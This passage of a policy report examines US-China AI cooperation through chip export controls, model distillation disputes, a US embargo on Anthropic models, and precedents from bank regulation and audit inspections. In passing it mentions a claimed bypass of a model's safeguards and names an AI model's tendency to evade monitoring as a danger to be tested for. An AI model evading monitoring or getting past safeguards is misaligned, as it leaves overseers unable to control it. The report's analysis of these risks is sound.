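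China's Anti-Monopoly Law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so regulators there might struggle to show that the companies' conduct affects competition in that market. Other American companies are more exposed. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law in connection with an earlier acquisition.

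If DeepSeek or Alibaba joined an American speed limit, it would need protection from competition law in all three jurisdictions. The companies could ask each authority separately. The European Commission could respond with a "comfort letter", like the one it sent in 2020 to let makers of generic medicines coordinate production for overcrowded hospitals. It would be more reliable for the governments to agree on the limit and write it into their own laws, so that every company was legally required to follow it in each market where it sold.

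## How do export controls and fears of theft limit cooperation?

If the United States and China wrote a common limit into law, it would apply to Chinese companies that the US government is trying to cut off from advanced chips. American developers also accuse several of these companies of copying their models. The two governments have kept talking about AI, but these disputes make it harder to share models, chips or test results. In June 2026, American restrictions also affected allies.

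### From selling chips to renting them

Under the American controls, a company that wants to export a chip above a set level of performance must first apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can limit what TSMC's plants in Taiwan supply to China.

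BIS introduced the main export controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS added a limit on "performance density" to stop buyers getting round the original threshold by ordering a larger number of smaller chips. BIS also required licences for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. It would normally refuse licence applications for China.

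Since then, the United States has moved both to tighten and to loosen its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced it. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. BIS began considering applications for such chips case by case in January 2026.

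According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia's approved H200 shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on them. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

China then restricted the same trade, letting in small numbers of H200s but requiring companies to keep most of the chips that the United States had allowed them to buy outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter, and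 gave no reason. Beijing's reluctance suggests that Washington could not gain much cooperation by offering more H200s.

Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the cloud company shipped nothing to its customer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

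The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or about 20 other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The clusters of 8,000 or more chips that Moonshot reportedly wanted to lease in Europe would be at least ten times the threshold.

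Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how BIS has tried to prevent evasion. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites. If a data centre's operator will not give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

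Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. But the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that the agency doubted it already had that power. Congress has not passed the bill.

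Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Other developers are less exposed. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, and that the consultant Paul Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

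### China's controls on minerals

China can restrict materials that American industry needs. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors, and mines 36% of the world's antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for expanded American chip controls.

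China then imposed export controls in April 2025 on seven rare earth elements, which are used in powerful magnets. Suppliers to American carmakers ran short within weeks, and analysts quoted in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* think this helped persuade Trump to negotiate. In October China added five more elements and announced that foreign producers using Chinese materials would have to follow its rules. The United States had long made similar demands of foreign chip factories.

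Later that month, in Busan, South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. The United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended its October controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025). The truce is the best evidence that export controls can be useful in a negotiation. But the two governments only traded concessions on trade restrictions, and neither promised anything about AI safety.

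China's suspension of its wider rare earth controls now runs until 10 January 2027, and its suspension of the minerals ban runs until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still requires licences for these minerals and still bans exports to American military users.

During the truce, China also gave its officials new powers to investigate foreign companies that discriminate against Chinese supply chains, and to seize their assets. China could, in principle, punish a data centre in Malaysia for dropping its Chinese customers to satisfy BIS.

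On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the data centre rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule took effect two days later, but on 24 November the ministry still extended the suspension of the minerals ban.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a developer obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights. The developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. In a 2024 Chinese project, researchers chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

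Developers everywhere train models on the answers of other models, often their own. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). By September, Anthropic's total for suspected campaigns had reached nearly 200 million exchanges. These counts don't measure how much any material collected improved the companies' models.

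That month, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named those four companies as well as StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

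Some of the dates in their advisory conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek had copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain part of the discrepancy, but Chinese officials could reasonably ask for better evidence.

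Chinese officials had already heard the complaint at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no specific commitment. Moonshot has attributed the performance of its K3 model to a new design rather than copying.

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering and data. Zhipu's experience offers some support for both accounts. Better safeguards against copying have helped delay its next flagship model, according to one person familiar with the matter, so copying probably mattered to the company. But in November Zhipu also released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as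 well as models about three times its size.

A limited agreement may be possible on where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator to clarify this, according to Reuters. American companies also want a clear line. Without one, American developers have reason to treat any large set of questions from China as an attempt to copy their model, even if the sender is testing its safety.

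### Bans by ownership

Companies have also added their own barriers. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore loses access too. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that the companies could use Claude to help build rival models.

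A ban like this stops honest customers more reliably than determined copiers, who can open accounts under false names, as Anthropic says they did. It also limits safety research, because a Chinese developer has no authorised way to repeat an American safety test on Claude unless Anthropic makes an exception.

China also restricts products by nationality. In November 2025 it said new state-funded data centres must use only Chinese AI chips, and in January 2026 it told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026).

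### When Washington locked out its allies

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the restriction covered every country outside the United States and every foreigner inside it. An official said the department acted after another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic had refused a government request to delay the release.

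Anthropic complied by shutting the models off for everyone, including Americans, and sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic Dispatches Staff to D.C., Racing to Resolve AI Export Restrictions*. The ban was brief, but it is unclear exactly when it ended or what Anthropic agreed to in return.

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the executive order that made federal reviews voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The letter showed that the government could still use export law to stop a release. Anthropic and the administration were already fighting over AI regulation and the military's use of Claude, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) notes, so allies could not easily tell whether the government had acted for security reasons or because of that dispute.

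The US embargo on Anthropic's latest models alarmed European officials. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*). Foreign diplomats had already complained to Kerry that Anthropic's early-access programme for the first Mythos model initially admitted only American participants.

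Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013, expects the June ban to add to the European distrust that followed. He remembers European governments looking for alternatives to American technology after the revelations, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the ban showed the government no longer cared about its own programme to export American AI.

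Nevertheless, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative, two weeks after the letter. They may have joined partly because they feared losing the United States as a supplier. At the G7 summit, Lutnick offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the best models, according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*. European governments want a firmer commitment, because Washington could withdraw that privilege as suddenly as it cut off access in June.

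Clear criteria would help, but the November rule deleted the only general American control on model weights, which dated from January 2025 and was not enforced. Allies therefore have no published threshold for predicting when Washington might block a model again. Such bans can also prevent joint testing. The June ban covered foreign governments, so Britain's AI Security Institute could not have tested the two models while the ban lasted, even to check the weakness that led to it.

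The data centre rule creates another problem for Europe, because European operators now need the US government's permission to rent large clusters of American chips to Chinese customers.

### Do controls destroy trust?

China's foreign ministry said the November rule went against the two countries' "consensus". But talks on AI have not so far followed the pattern we would expect if controls destroyed the trust that cooperation needs, which is to stall when Washington adds restrictions and recover when it relaxes them.

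| Date | Change in restrictions | Contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Tighter American chip controls take effect on the 17th | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks on the 15th |
| December 2024 | The US widens its chip controls; China bans some mineral exports | The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is about two weeks old |
| January 2026 | The US allows licensed H200 sales | No dialogue; the leaders agree to one only in May |
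| September 2026 | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying | First session of the dialogue; agreement on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | The data centre rule takes effect on the 19th | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen that day; no confirmed dialogue session |

New restrictions have not automatically ended the talks. The talks restarted in spring 2026 because of the Mythos model, not because restrictions were eased in January.

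The dates cannot show what the governments would have agreed to without the controls. Leaders plan summits months ahead, so Xi's warm welcome for Trump in Shenzhen is weak evidence of how much Xi trusts him. Domestic politics may also explain the timing of the November rule. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned days before, though he returned a week after the rule came out. Fear of powerful models gave Washington a reason both to restrict them and to talk, so the restrictions and the talks could have coincided without either causing the other.

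A more convincing version of the argument is that new restrictions can break informal understandings. Before November, the two governments seemed to have a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals, according to The Business Times. American officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly. A new restriction then gave China reason to doubt that an informal American promise on AI would last any longer than that bargain had.

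The effect of a broken understanding depends on how much a government trusted its rival beforehand. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government cooperates only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If a broken understanding cut China's confidence from 70% to 60%, China would stop cooperating. A fall from 40% to 30% would not change its behavior, because it would not have been cooperating anyway.

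Restrictions can also give the weaker side a reason to talk. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a "spiral" of controls and saw Trump as its best chance to do it. Treasury Secretary Bessent is in an awkward position because he leads the AI dialogue for the United States and his department helped write the rule.

### Does a secure lead make room for talks?

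Anthropic makes the opposite case in *2028* (2026). It wants the United States to close the loopholes in chip controls and stop unauthorised distillation. It thinks these measures, which would restrict some of its competitors, could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies on both sides are more likely to skip safety tests and governments are more reluctant to regulate. It says that with a large lead, the United States could be more cautious and would have more influence over AI safety in China.

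The first half of the argument is plausible. In the race models described earlier, rivals usually compete less when one is far ahead, and a leader with a year's advantage can spend three months on testing and still be ahead. The second half is weaker. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Those companies were already behind, and that had not made them open about safety. If they fell further behind, they might even cut more corners to catch up.

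The talks held in 2026 do not settle whether an American lead makes cooperation more likely. They resumed after Mythos gave the United States a clear lead in finding software flaws, which fits Anthropic's argument. But they continued while Chinese models were closing the gap on benchmarks, so a large and growing lead was not necessary for talks. When Trump felt confident that America was ahead, he agreed to talk but refused to slow down. A lead may make it easier for a government to accept limits, but it also reduces the incentive to do so.

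China would also have to accept the arrangement, and it may prefer to build up its own chip industry first. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% the day after BIS released the data centre rule, because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. For now, the gap in chips seems to be growing. According to a forecast cited by Anthropic, Huawei's output of computing power, already small, will halve relative to Nvidia's in 2027.

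The American lead is also less secure than it appears from the chip figures, because American industry depends on Chinese minerals. In The Business Times' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs*, the consultant Alfredo Montufar-Helu says Washington was acknowledging China's growing leverage when it earlier eased some chip controls.

Early 2027 will test both arguments harder, because the trade truce, China's suspension of the minerals ban and the grace period for data centres all expire within six weeks of each other. BIS will decide on those licences case by case, so both governments will be tempted to bargain over individual data centres and mineral shipments while their officials are also supposed to set up an incident channel.

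## What does the governance of global finance show?

Governments that compete over banking have still agreed on common rules for banks and checked each other's compliance. In one case, China let American inspectors read confidential files. The threat of losing access to a valuable market helped bring about these arrangements. Western governments have also used exclusion as a weapon, cutting Iranian and Russian banks off from the network that carries most international payment messages.

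### How bank capital rules spread without a treaty

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before depositors and lenders lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so a government that requires more capital than other governments do puts its own banks at a disadvantage. A government that requires longer safety tests for AI models puts its own AI companies at a similar disadvantage.

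Central bank governors from a group of rich countries founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974. Tom Wheeler's argument for enforceable AI standards, published by Brookings, wrongly dates the committee to after the 2008 crisis. BIS's *History* traces it to the collapse in 1974 of Bankhaus Herstatt in Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States. German officials closed Herstatt after other banks had paid it in marks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in New York, so one badly supervised bank caused losses in several countries.

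The committee's 1988 accord set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company, but only $4 million for a mortgage loan of the same size, which counted at half weight.

The committee cannot make law. Its members promise to apply the standards in full to their internationally active banks, then write them into national rules that their own supervisors enforce. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, virtually every country with such banks introduced the 1988 framework, including countries outside the committee. The United States and Britain had made this more likely in 1987 by agreeing on capital rules between themselves. Japanese banks needed to do business in New York and London, so Japan had good reason to negotiate a wider accord.

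China joined in 2009, when the committee admitted several large emerging economies. By then the rules were two decades old. This history supports starting with a small group and adding China later, but it applies less well to AI because Chinese developers are already close behind the American leaders, while Chinese banks mattered little to international finance in 1988.

Since 2012, members have also assessed each other. According to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*, assessors check whether a member adopted the rules on time, whether its rules match the standard, and whether banks applying them get the intended results. Assessors rated China "compliant" in 2013. A year later they rated the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant". Many members corrected their rules during these reviews. But the EU faced no penalty, and it kept a rule with strong domestic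 support that let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses.

Governments have been slow to adopt the latest standards, which the committee completed in 2017. China's version took effect in January 2024, most of the EU's has been in force since 2025, and Britain issued final rules in January 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026). Compliance Monitor's *Cracks appear in Basel III unity as EU delays Endgame reforms* reports that the EU postponed some of the rules by a year so that its banks would not face them before their foreign rivals did.

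American regulators were the main cause of that worry. Their 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by 16%. After banks objected, a 2024 version would have raised them by 9% for the largest. The March 2026 package would lower them by 4.8% for the largest banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). These figures cover slightly different groups of banks and rules, but they show how much room a government has when it turns an international standard into law. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve still had no final rule, though it expected one shortly (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)).

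Nine years would be too long to wait for a standard for frontier models. An AI committee would probably do better to agree on testing methods, which change slowly, and let its technical staff update the thresholds.

### When banks measured their own risk

The Basel rules also show what can happen when companies measure the risks that determine their obligations. In 1996 the committee began letting banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for trading risks. It extended this approach to loans in 2004. After the 2008 crisis, many investors stopped believing the banks' figures, and the committee's studies found worrying differences in how banks calculated risk.

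The 2017 standards therefore include a floor. A bank may use its own model, but the result cannot fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Suppose a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets as €50 billion with its own model and €100 billion with the standard formula. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of those assets, its own figure would require €4 billion. The floor raises the assets figure to €72.5 billion and the required capital to €5.8 billion.

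AI companies mostly design their own safety tests, which gives them about as much freedom as banks had before the floor. Governments could copy the floor by choosing a common test whose result sets the minimum safeguards, whatever the company's own assessment. They could not copy the formula, because regulators can add up a bank's risks in euros, but nobody knows how to add a model's knowledge of pathogens to its tendency to evade monitoring, so each danger would need its own floor.

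### Public lists of countries with weak controls

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and the FATF later began setting standards against the financing of terrorism too. The United States was a founding member, and China joined in 2007. The FATF's wider network now has more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to the FATF (2026).

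Experts from other countries check whether a country's laws meet the standards, then visit to see whether the laws work. They might ask how often reports from banks lead to prosecutions. Members then discuss and adopt the experts' report. A country with serious weaknesses can go on the "grey list" if it agrees to a plan and a timetable for fixing them. The "black list" is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the FATF asks members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but so far asks only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

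Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the FATF's grey list. After it was listed in October 2024, it tightened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and brought more money-laundering cases. In June 2026 the FATF judged the country's reform plan substantially complete and arranged a visit to confirm this, and in October it took Côte d'Ivoire off the list (allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026)).

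Grey-listing by the FATF puts pressure on a country mostly by making banks and investors more cautious. The FATF cannot fine anyone, and grey-listing does not require American banks to make extra checks on every customer from the country. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The exact figure is uncertain because it is hard to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the problems that put a country on it. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing also made countries more likely to outlaw the financing of terrorism.

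However, passing a law is easier than enforcing it. In the world's least developed countries, assessors rated 84% of the outcomes they examined as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Listing can also harm people who have nothing to do with crime, because cautious foreign banks may delay or refuse payments to a listed country. The FATF warns that controls on Myanmar should not interrupt humanitarian aid or the money that migrants send home.

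The FATF's lists work least well on powerful countries. In 2016 assessors failed the United States on its rules for finding out who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on its black list. The FATF decides by consensus, and an AI body that decided the same way could hardly list the United States or China if both were members.

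Trade restrictions might work better on countries other than the United States and China. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify governments' oversight of civilian AI, instead of certifying each company. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. This might persuade a government to oversee large data centres that it would otherwise host without asking what customers did there. It would do little about a laboratory in California or Beijing unless the American or Chinese government had already accepted the rules.

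### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

Accounting offers the closest precedent for one rival inspecting the other's firms. A company whose shares trade in the United States must have its accounts audited by a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator. The board inspects a sample of that firm's audits. It does this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade Chinese authorities would not allow full inspections. Chinese law barred companies, on national security grounds, from handing over potentially sensitive information, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

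American investors lost money because of this in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress responded that year with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bars companies from trading on American markets if a foreign government blocks inspections of their auditors for three years in a row. The PCAOB formally found in 2021 that China was blocking it. Roughly 200 companies, worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, faced a ban, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

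The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's summary of the terms lists three rights:

- inspectors choose the firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials;
- they see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and can keep what they need;
- they can interview anyone who worked on the audits.

China's securities regulator stressed different details, mainly that documents would pass through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. Inspectors could view some personal data but not copy it. Each government could therefore tell its public that it had protected its main interests.

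The PCAOB tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB says they deliberately picked audits of the kind China had refused to open before, including those of large state-owned companies. They set two deadlines for transferring documents, and Chinese officials met both. In December 2022 the board ruled that it had complete access. In the same month, Congress shortened the deadline for a future ban from three years to two.

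Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had also announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. This reduced what China stood to reveal and probably made the inspections easier for Beijing to accept.

According to the PCAOB (2023), inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and three of the four by PwC. A serious deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were false. PwC told CNN (2023) that inspectors had not found a wrong opinion in any of the audits. The PCAOB said such deficiency rates were normal for a first inspection.

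In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Its inspectors later also found deficiencies at the Chinese and Hong Kong firms of Deloitte and EY (Flook and Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Problems Twice in a Row*). By 2025 the PCAOB had inspected the firms that audited 99% of US-listed Chinese companies by market value.

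It is harder to judge whether China still gives full access. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *The Appropriate Legal Process for the Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* (2025) criticizes the PCAOB for publishing little about how much it can see. In February 2026 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). The PCAOB's chairman spent four days in China in October, watching inspections in Shanghai and meeting senior regulators in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The agreement has thus survived four years of disputes over chips, tariffs and Taiwan.

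Meanwhile, the United States has weakened its own inspectors. The commission replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, sharply cut its budget and required staff cuts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). The threat behind the agreement has also shrunk. The combined value of US-listed Chinese companies fell from $2.1 trillion to about $1.1 trillion by March 2025, and the money they raised in new American listings fell from $14 billion in 2021 to $2 billion in 2024. However, the number of listed companies rose from 265 to 286 in the 14 months before March 2025, according to USCC's *Chinese companies listed major US stock exchanges* (2025).

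The most useful feature for AI is that American inspectors check the auditor's work by reading its working papers, and do not search the company's offices. A Chinese official could similarly review how an independent evaluator had tested an American model, without holding the model's weights.

Such a reviewer should look for checks that rely on records produced by the company being checked. In July 2026, for example, the PCAOB revoked the registration of Zhen Hui, a small Hong Kong audit firm. Ho (2026) explains in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* that the firm had checked its clients' sales against the clients' own invoices, without confirming that the clients had done the work. An AI evaluator who relied on a developer's own logs would make the same mistake.

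The comparison with AI has limits. The audit agreement is formally mutual, but in practice Americans inspect Chinese firms, because Chinese companies listed in New York to raise money. With frontier models, each side would want to inspect the other's. A detailed safety test also reveals more of commercial value than an auditor's papers, because it can show a competitor how a model works or how to misuse it.

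### When a shared network becomes a weapon

Banks founded SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, in 1973 to replace slow and error-prone telex messages. Most banks use it to send each other instructions for international payments, but it does not hold or move money. Its usefulness gave governments two kinds of power, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019. A state with authority over a central network can watch what passes through it and shut others out.

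The United States used the first power after the attacks of September 2001, when the Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. The EU used the second in 2012, when it required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. SWIFT reconnected them in 2016 under the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States left that agreement, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again under American pressure, although the EU opposed the new sanctions and international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. In March 2022 the EU had SWIFT remove seven Russian banks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

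Other governments prepared for the same treatment. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in 2014, so Russia built its own system to process domestic card payments. When both companies suspended operations in Russia in 2022, Russians could still use their existing cards at home. China opened its own system for international payments in yuan in 2015. It handled about 80 trillion yuan of payments in 2021 and 175 trillion in 2024.

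Both the audit law and the sanctions used exclusion as a threat. But the audit law set a narrow condition that China could meet, and the PCAOB withdrew its finding within months of China meeting it. Iran's banks lost their access even though inspectors had confirmed Iran's compliance. A government that expects to be excluded even if it complies will avoid depending on a shared system.

The danger is greater in AI because so much of the infrastructure is American. Suppose the United States and China agreed that chips in large data centres should stop working if their owner broke a limit on training. If Washington controlled the mechanism, it could also use it in a crisis over Taiwan. Even a shared register of data centres would help each side choose targets for sabotage. After the American rules of November 2026 on renting computing power, China would have little reason to believe promises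 about how the mechanism or the register would be used. An incident channel is safer because neither side loses anything it needs if the other stops answering.

### What AI has and what it lacks

Several people have proposed an AI body like those that oversee global finance. In 2023 Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board". They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. That board has no legal powers, but its members are the finance ministries, central banks and regulators that do. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, also meant for the G20, could lead to something similar.

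Such a body would start with some of the conditions that helped in finance and without others.

| Condition | In finance | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Common losses** | Bank failures in 1974 cost banks in several countries | Both powers are exposed to engineered diseases and runaway agents, but have not yet suffered a large loss together |
| **Few regulators** | A small group of central bankers who have met three or four times a year since 1975 | Few companies to supervise, but no matching group of officials |
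| **Market access as a penalty** | Foreign banks needed London and New York; Chinese companies wanted American investors | Strong in the EU and for buyers of American chips; weak between the United States and China |
| **A common measure** | Capital, in money | Test scores that depend on how the tester runs the test |

The easiest gap to fill would be the lack of a group of officials responsible for AI. Central bankers in 1974 knew whom to call and had the authority to act on what they agreed, but responsibility for AI is still divided in Washington and unclear in Beijing. The testing institutes could fill this role if China's testers joined them and the institutes gained some influence over their own governments' rules.

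Market access is the harder problem. The audit agreement worked because Chinese companies still stood to lose their American listings. The US government could threaten Alibaba's listing in New York, but Zhipu and MiniMax raised their money in Hong Kong. The United States has already restricted most of the chips it could offer in return for access to Chinese laboratories. China cannot threaten to exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, because they do not serve its market.

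Europe has the best chance of using the method on both American and Chinese developers. The AI Office could publish one narrow condition for selling a frontier model in the EU, such as letting its inspectors review an outside evaluator's complete records, and apply it equally to OpenAI and DeepSeek. The threat of losing access to the EU market would matter more to OpenAI, which earns subscription income in Europe, than to DeepSeek, which gives its models away.

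## What does cooperation in other technologies show?

Companies and rival governments have worked together on several technologies, from mobile phones to chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The arrangements that lasted best usually made it expensive for a company to stay outside them. A phone that does not follow the common standard cannot connect, and an airliner without a recognised certificate cannot fly passengers abroad. Arrangements without this cost have had larger gaps. None of the six arrangements described here stopped a government from restricting technology it considered vital to its security.

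### Chipmakers and their governments

The World Semiconductor Council brings together the chip industry associations of China, Taiwan (under the name "Chinese Taipei"), Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States. It grew out of a 1996 agreement between the United States and Japan, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The World Semiconductor Council* (2016), and China joined about ten years later. An association can join only if its government has abolished tariffs on chips or promised to do so quickly, according to *Semiconductors*, a page from the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

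Each year the associations agree on a joint statement and take it to a meeting of officials from the same six places. Executives from AMD, TSMC, Samsung and Bosch led delegations to the June 2026 session in Geneva. Competition lawyers attended throughout, according to the World Semiconductor Council (2026). AI companies could easily take the same precaution.

The council helped persuade governments to remove tariffs on chips, including newer products that combine several chips in one package. It has also won smaller concessions. In 2025 it reported that some foreign companies had joined a Chinese working group on encryption standards, after two years of talks about access (World Semiconductor Council's *WSC Joint Statement* (2025)).

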